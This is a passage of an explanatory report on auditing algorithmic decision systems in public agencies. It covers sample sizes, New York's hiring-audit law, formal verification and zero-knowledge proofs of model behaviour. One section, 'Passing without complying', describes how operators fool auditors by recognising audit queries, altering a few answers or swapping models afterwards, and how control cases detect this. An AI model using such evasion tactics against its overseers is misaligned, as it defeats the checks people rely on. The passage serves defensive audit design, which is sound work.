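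For a benefits agency, records and documents will probably reveal more than the model's internals. HMRC's decision to move its employment check and the legal doubts about Robodebt did great damage, and an auditor could have examined every parameter of a model without finding either. But records have gaps too. Neither Galdón-Clavell nor Barcelona Activa could see how TalentClue matched candidates to searches. The agency kept no record of the people each search left out and did not systematically record what happened to those it shortlisted. Auditors cannot recover unrecorded facts, whatever access they have, which is why *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026) argues that public bodies must design their systems for audit from the outset.

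*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that nobody has a complete view of an AI system. A company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users may encounter behaviour that never occurs in controlled tests. Operators also cannot reasonably give every auditor full access for every audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that queries and minimal information may be enough after a minor update, while a large jump in capability calls for partial access to the model and substantial information about it. An agency could apply the same principle, with a short check when it corrects a data import and a full audit when it replaces the model.

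Readers also need to know how much an audit relied on the operator's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for developers of the most capable models. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information the company supplies. At the highest, they have enough evidence, including governance records and staff interviews, to rule out any deception that would matter. Brundage and colleagues say the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

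### Drawing the sample and finding the right answers

To check precision, the auditor draws 400 of the invented agency's 5,000 flagged claims at random. Caseworkers from outside the agency decide each claim again from the original evidence, without seeing the score or the agency's decision. Two of them work on each file separately, and a third settles disagreements. If they find that 120 of the 400 were ineligible, precision is 30%, with a margin of error of

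1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take 1,600 claims.

Missing replies can add more uncertainty to an audit's results than chance does. Suppose 40 of the 400 claimants never reply to the caseworkers, and 108 of the other 360 are ineligible. Precision is then 27% if all 40 were eligible and 37% if all 40 were ineligible. The auditor should publish both figures instead of counting everyone who didn't reply as ineligible.

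Comparing false-positive rates takes a different sample. The number of eligible claimants she needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% "power"). For the agency's rates of 2.7% and 7.3%, she needs about 340 eligible claimants per group. For a gap of only 2 points, between 2.7% and 4.7%, she needs about 1,400.

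Checking the claims the system did not flag takes the most work. The auditor cannot pick eligible claimants from a list, because she has to establish who is eligible. To find 340 eligible claimants in each group, she would have to investigate about 700 claims, some 650 of which were never flagged. The agency has made no earlier enquiry into those claims, so she would have to ask hundreds of people nobody suspects for payslips and tenancy agreements.

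If she can trust the agency's totals, she can avoid most of this work, several hundred investigations in all, though she has to check that the records are complete. She samples 400 flagged claims, 200 from each group, and finds that 70% of the flags in each were wrong, give or take 6.4 points. The system flagged 3,000 claims in group A and 2,000 in group B, so the false-positive rate is 2.4% to 2.9% in group A and 6.6% to 8.0% in group B. She does not know exactly how many eligible claimants each group contains, but this has little effect on the rates. If the system had missed 1,000 ineligible claims in group B instead of 200, the rate there would rise only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

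There is no such shortcut for recall, the share of ineligible claims that the system catches. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims, she would find about five ineligible ones. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 150 to 1,100 missed claims in the whole caseload, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 91%. A single figure for recall based on so few claims is therefore not very informative.

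### Passing without complying

Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. According to internal documents described by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what looked fraudulent. As a result, the search results made scams look rarer than they were. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that Meta avoided both a crackdown and the cost of checking ads systematically.

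An operator that recognises an auditor's queries can do something similar by changing very few answers. Suppose the auditor sends the invented agency's system 340 eligible claims from each group, and the system flags 9 in group A and 25 in group B. If the agency clears ten of the 25 before replying, the gap falls below the permitted 2 points. The agency has altered ten of 680 answers and left the live system unchanged. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number of changes is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In their example, two altered answers out of 400 hide a gap of one percentage point.

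One defence is to include control cases, for which the auditor already knows the live system's decisions, perhaps because claimants have shown her their letters. If the agency alters even one control, she can detect the manipulation. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, 50 controls chosen at random from the 680 claims would catch those ten changes 52% of the time, and 200 controls about 95% of the time, provided the agency cannot tell which claims are controls. The auditor can do much better by placing controls among the claims the agency has most reason to alter. If five of the 25 flagged claims in group B are controls, she has a 94% chance of catching an agency that clears ten of the 25. The agency could respond by wrongly flagging ten more claims in group A instead, so she needs controls there too. She could also use cryptography to hide the real audit questions in a much larger set, which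 forces a dishonest operator to falsify more answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies a related defence. The auditor collects cases whose correct answers she has established independently, and becomes suspicious if the system's answers differ too much from the correct ones. She must keep these cases private, because an operator that knows them can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. This defence is less exact than comparing answers with real letters, because even honest systems make mistakes. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some errors, and an operator can hide a little unfairness within that tolerance.

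Operators can also choose a favourable explanation. In the earlier worked example, changing the comparison case made a claimant's late reports count in her favour instead of against her, although her score stayed the same. An agency accused of penalising late reports could show the auditor the second calculation, and every number in it would be correct. The auditor should choose the method herself, then vary the disputed factor in real files to see whether the scores change.

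The third trick is to change the system after the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the example of a platform that shows auditors a lenient content moderation model, then returns to a stricter, biased one. An auditor can make this harder by rerunning a fixed set of cases at unannounced times and comparing the answers with letters from the same week. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) examines which updates an owner could make without changing the property the auditor has tested, which might remove the need for a new audit after each small revision.

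Audit results also go out of date even when no one is being deceptive. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Which files reach a reviewer

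An auditor who tests the model and the reviewers separately can still miss a fault in the rule that connects them. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how large that fault can be. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with labels from human coders. She tried eight reasonable set-ups, varying things such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

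The set-ups' accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on which set-up Yorke used. She then applied a kind of rule described in British guidance, which sends uncertain answers to a person. She counted any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 as uncertain.

| Set-up | Share sent to a reviewer | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers not sent |
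|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

Across all eight, the share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. With step-by-step reasoning, nearly every score was close to 1, whether or not the answer matched the human label. Yorke warns that her procedure may have read the score before the model had settled on its answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a public body could easily make the same mistake and still say that people review uncertain cases.

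Suppose the invented agency sent only uncertain flags to its reviewers, who catch 60% of the wrong ones they see, and that wrong flags were equally common among certain and uncertain flags. If 41.0% of flags were uncertain, the reviewers would see 2,050 files and spare about 860 eligible people. If 0.9% were uncertain, they would see 45 files and spare 19. The reviewers would score equally well on a test with planted cases at either rate.

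Yorke also found that dropping the questions on which the set-ups disagreed raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. A supplier can therefore make the same system look more accurate by leaving out "ambiguous" cases. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label but the human coders gave another, though the coders were not necessarily right. When an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis, the coders filed the question under crime, while three set-ups chose social welfare. An auditor who relies on human answers should therefore report how often her own caseworkers disagreed.

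Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents that set requirements or guidance for AI in public services. They require or recommend testing and human oversight but mostly leave the measures and pass marks to providers and public bodies. For example, six national audit offices, including Britain's, recommend in a joint guide running the same prompt several times but do not specify how much the answers may differ. The experiment's percentages will not apply to other systems, because it covers one model and one task and no reviewers took part, but it does provide a list of things to check.

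### Reporting and following up

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access an auditor had and which methods she used to interpret her audit. The invented agency's auditor should therefore state both, along with the system version she tested, the dates, the missing data and anything the agency refused to show her. Brundage and colleagues would let the audited organisation correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

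The audit report should also name the official who must respond to each finding and set a date for the retest. Without an inventory of an agency's AI systems, a follow-up may cover only those the agency chooses to mention. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. The city said it was reviewing the state Comptroller's recommendations.

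### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is being used. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law sets no limit on the disparities, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large ones.

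That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the documents on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if the tool largely determines the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so the other employers had not necessarily broken it. Of 26 that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

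Employers also had a reason to stay silent, since a published disparity could help someone sue them for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

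Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. The larger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the unidentified applicants belonged to whichever group was being compared, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths. On the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

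Some audits used little or no data from the employer's own hiring. The law permits artificial test data when real data is insufficient, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format, and a version number for each tool.

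Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

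New York's experience shows that a law can require audits and still leave the public unable to tell whether discrimination has fallen. It does not show that compulsory audits are useless, because the city never tried them with a clear scope, proper data and active enforcement. A law for benefits agencies could avoid null compliance by requiring every agency to file a return, even if only to declare that it uses no such system.

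### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the result, but still depends on the client for next year's fee. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection gave tools a verdict, and none of its published audits recorded a fail. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and their third-party auditors.

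A funder can also limit what an audit examines. Galdón-Clavell identified privacy and governance as possible risks at Barcelona Activa, but the terms of her funding confined the audit to bias and fairness. She discloses this limit, so readers can take it into account.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body to supervise auditors, as one does for American accountancy firms. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, but these proposals would constrain them.

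As Yorke notes, the European Union's AI Act generally lets providers of the systems a benefits agency uses assess their own compliance, so an outside audit depends on a regulator, a public audit office or a term in the purchase contract. The invented agency could pay a fixed annual sum to the national audit office, which would choose the auditor, set the scope and publish the report whatever the findings. The auditor would then lose nothing by reporting a failure. In New York, the Comptroller, whom neither the employers nor the department had hired, found the other 16 problems.

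## Proving properties, including without disclosure

An auditor who samples claims can miss a fault that affects few of them, and an operator can refuse to show her the model. Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a property holds for every possible input. Cryptographic proofs let an operator show which model it applied to a claim without revealing the model.

### Checking every branch

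Suppose the invented agency replaced its model with a small decision tree and wanted to prove that changing a claimant's nationality alone never changes the decision. (All figures for this agency are illustrative.) The tree has six endpoints:

| Endpoint | Income discrepancy | Late reports | Nationality | Time on record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under €200 | Any | Any | Any | Pay |
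| 2 | €200 or more | 2 or more | Any | Any | Stop |
| 3 | €200 or more | 0 or 1 | Citizen | Under 1 year | Stop |
| 4 | €200 or more | 0 or 1 | Citizen | 1 year or more | Pay |
| 5 | €200 or more | 0 or 1 | Non-citizen | Under 2 years | Stop |
| 6 | €200 or more | 0 or 1 | Non-citizen | 2 years or more | Pay |

The property fails if a claimant could move from a "stop" endpoint to a "pay" endpoint by changing only nationality. There are three endpoints of each kind, so there are nine pairs to check. In eight of them the other conditions contradict each other, since a claimant cannot have both two late reports and fewer than two. The exception is endpoints 4 and 5, where a claimant with a €200 discrepancy, one late report and 18 months on record keeps her payment if she is a citizen and loses it if she is not.

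If the agency applies the same time limit to everyone, this counterexample disappears, and the property holds for every possible claim. Testing a sample of claims might have missed the fault. If one claim in 1,000 falls into the gap, an auditor who swapped the nationality in 400 random claims would find nothing two-thirds of the time.

An agency can also satisfy this property trivially by never giving the model anyone's nationality, but the proof then shows little. If the tree used the type of identity document instead, changing nationality alone would not change the result, yet almost everyone with a foreign passport would face the stricter limit. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) also warn in *FairZK* that removing a sensitive attribute does not work, because correlated attributes can carry the same bias. The agency could prove a stronger property in which the document type changes along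 with the nationality, but someone would first have to recognize that the two are linked.

Other properties may be more useful to claimants, such as a guarantee that having one fewer late report never changes the decision from paying to stopping payment. For the short scoring formula used earlier, the proof takes one line: each late report adds 2 points, so having fewer can only lower the score.

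### Verifying neural networks

Nobody can list the branches of a large neural network, so most verifiers work with ranges of inputs:

1. Take a range, such as all claimants with up to three late reports and a discrepancy of up to €100.
2. Calculate, layer by layer, limits that the network's internal values cannot exceed.
3. If the upper limit on the final score is below the threshold, the network flags nobody in that range.
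4. If the limits are too loose to settle the matter, split the range and repeat, while also searching for a counterexample.

To check the nationality property, a verifier can link two copies of the network, give them inputs that are identical except for nationality, and look for a case where their outputs differ. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) compares copies in this way and explains that the usual robustness tests are not enough because they examine small changes around one input, whereas this property has to hold for every input.

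The difference matters when suppliers quote the size of the networks they can verify. The largest network in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had 138 million parameters, but its task was to rule out errors when pixels in particular images changed. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 parameters. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

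A proof may therefore be feasible for a small network that scores claims from 15 recorded facts, but it is not feasible for a language model that reads the whole file. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as "path explosion", meaning that the possible routes through a network multiply too fast to explore. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from a network that a verifier has already proved fair for all inputs.

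Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner was among them, with one such failure. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check. Until then, an agency should probably ask for agreement between two independently written tools.

### Sealing the model in an envelope

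Formal verification usually requires access to the model. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a way for outsiders to check decisions when the model, the claimant's data or both must stay secret. Their main concern is procedural regularity, their term for deciding every case under rules that the institution fixed in advance and applies consistently.

The basic tool is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The agency combines the model file with a random key and runs both through a function that produces a short fingerprint. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint or find a different model that fits it. The key matters most when the secret has few plausible values, as a person's income does. Without a key, anybody could discover the income by computing the fingerprint of each plausible figure until one matched.

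The agency publishes the model's fingerprint before using the model, perhaps in an official gazette. Each decision then goes as follows:

1. The agency commits to the claimant's recorded facts and to the result.
2. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, applied to those facts, gives that result. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else about the model.
3. The claimant receives the key to her own facts and result, so she can read them. Her adviser's software checks the proof.
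4. If she appeals, a court can order the agency to open the commitment to the model and confirm that it existed before her claim.

If every claimant's proof refers to the same fingerprint, the agency cannot have used a harsher model for some claimants. It also cannot substitute a different model after an audit, provided the auditor tested the committed one. Kroll and colleagues add that a proof could cover a second run of the same case with the claimant's gender reversed. They suggest that if an agency loses or destroys the key, an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing contents.

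*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these ideas to secret surveillance orders in the United States. It describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions, prove that they behaved consistently, and jointly compute statistics without revealing who is under surveillance.

### How a proof can convince without showing

The agency's software first rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, then combines them into a claim that two polynomials are identical. The checker tests this claim at a random point. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the checker picks from a billion points, a false claim about lines passes at most one time in a billion. Curves can meet more often, but their degree limits how many times, and real systems choose from far more than a billion points.

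*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how provers extend this to the huge sums inside a neural network. The sumcheck method halves the number of terms in each round, so 30 rounds reduce a sum of about a billion terms to one. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table. The prover also masks the values it sends with random numbers, so the checker learns nothing about the originals.

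Checking a proof is quick, but producing one is far slower than making the decision, because the agency has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

### What proofs cost

*DiFR* (November 2025) still called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models in production. It cited 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and extrapolated this to 18 days for a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports the author's own system and describes Anthropic's FlashProve. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on an auditor's test.

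| What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable: a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Does not hide the model | Solberg |
| FlashProve: the next token after a 1,024-token text | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them active per token | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Checks one token per proof by default | Solberg |
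| FairZK: a limit on the gap between two groups | 47 million | 343 seconds | Relies on summary statistics about the groups | Zhang and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT: the score on an auditor's test text | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Timing covers only the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | About 1,000 times as long as the step itself | Xia and colleagues |

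If the invented agency used a language model to read a 4,096-token file for each claim, proving the 5,000 flagged decisions would occupy one graphics processor for just over five days at Sable's speed. It would cost about $320 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, which the agency could easily afford. But each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on an ordinary processor core, so it suits an auditor better than a claimant with a phone. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model, and recommends the system for models whose parameters are already public.

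Scoring models are usually much smaller than language models, so proving time should be less of an obstacle. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), one early system took 88.3 seconds to prove a prediction by a well-known image classifier, and a later one took 2.2 seconds.

A harder problem is that most of these systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The agency would have to make its real decisions with the whole-number version, because the proof would not cover decisions made with the original.

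Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by checking samples of the calculation the provider actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large deceptions, such as serving a cheaper model, and stricter ones require more computation. The default settings would do little to reassure a claimant who suspects that somebody interfered with her case alone. Other systems also save time by checking only part of the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers and has been run on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens selected paths through the network and took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a full calculation.

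### Proving fairness and training

An agency could prove that its model is fair by proving thousands of individual decisions and comparing the results across groups, but this is slow. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system that would need an estimated four days for a network with 62,000 parameters. The result would also hold only for the cases tested. FairZK instead calculates a limit on the gap between groups directly from the model's parameters and summary statistics, such as each group's average income.

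FairZK limits the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a given result. The invented agency's requirement concerns wrongly stopped payments, so it also depends on who was actually eligible. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis extends to measures that use true outcomes, but someone still has to investigate to establish those outcomes.

An operator could also pass a test by tailoring its model to the test data. Liang and colleagues prevent this by having the developer commit to the model before the auditor chooses the test cases. The developer then proves the committed model's score on those cases, and the auditor could make that score a gap between two groups. The proof does not show which data the model learned from. Proving a full training run still takes too much computation for large models, and Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed about 15 minutes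 for each training iteration of an image network. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) measures group fairness on the cases an operator has actually decided and uses random checks to catch an operator that alters them.

### Trusting a chip instead

Secure hardware is a much faster alternative. The chip isolates a program from the rest of the machine, takes a fingerprint of it as it loads, and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer controls. An adviser can compare this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, with the fingerprint of the version the auditor examined. The fingerprint has to cover the model's parameters as well as the program, or the agency could load a different model into the same software. Such hardware can also protect secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using it to secure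 model weights and users' data.

In exchange, everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to side channels, such as power use or timing that reveals secrets. Someone who extracted a signing key could attest to a program that never ran. For a benefits agency this risk may be acceptable, because an official who wants to change a threshold probably can't break a chip. It is less acceptable if people suspect the state itself, which physically holds the machine and could pressure the manufacturer.

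### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid even if the inputs are false. For example, the agency could prove that its committed model flagged the claimant with the duplicated €200 payment.

Missing records cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving that a bank lends fairly, the examiner supplies a random number that determines which loans are tested. The bank cannot choose those loans, but it could first remove loans that suggest unfair lending from the full set. *ZK-SR117* states that its design does not prevent this. To detect the removal, an examiner would need an independent count of the loans, perhaps from the payment system.

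Proving that a program followed a rule also does not show that the rule is good or lawful, as Kroll and colleagues accept. Robodebt could have issued every unlawful debt with a valid proof that it had applied income averaging consistently. In reply to Kroll and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) argues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination. This is a strong objection to treating a proof as a certificate of fairness, but not to using one to rule out tampering.

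Whoever chooses the property to prove also decides what the proof can reveal. If an agency proves that nationality has no direct effect on a score, the proof may not cover the effect of identity documents or what caseworkers do after they see the score.

### When a log is enough

For most public agencies, a simpler arrangement would achieve nearly as much. Each night, the invented agency could send the national audit office the model version, the recorded facts and the result for every claim it had decided. The audit office could then rerun any or all of the decisions. Each rerun would take about as much computation as the original calculation, whereas Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation they cover.

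This works if the audit office is allowed to see the model and the data, and receives the records before anyone knows which cases will end in dispute. The rerun must also give the same answer, so a system that makes random choices has to record the starting value, or "seed", that determines them. With little extra work, the agency can add a commitment by publishing a fingerprint of each day's log. Then even the agency and the audit office together could not rewrite the log later without somebody noticing.

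Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using when no single body is allowed to see everything or when the people affected do not trust the custodian. Surveillance orders are a good example, because publishing them would defeat their purpose and the public has reason to want more than the court's assurance. A supplier that refuses to show its model even to an auditor creates a similar problem, but an agency can usually avoid this by requiring access in the purchase contract.
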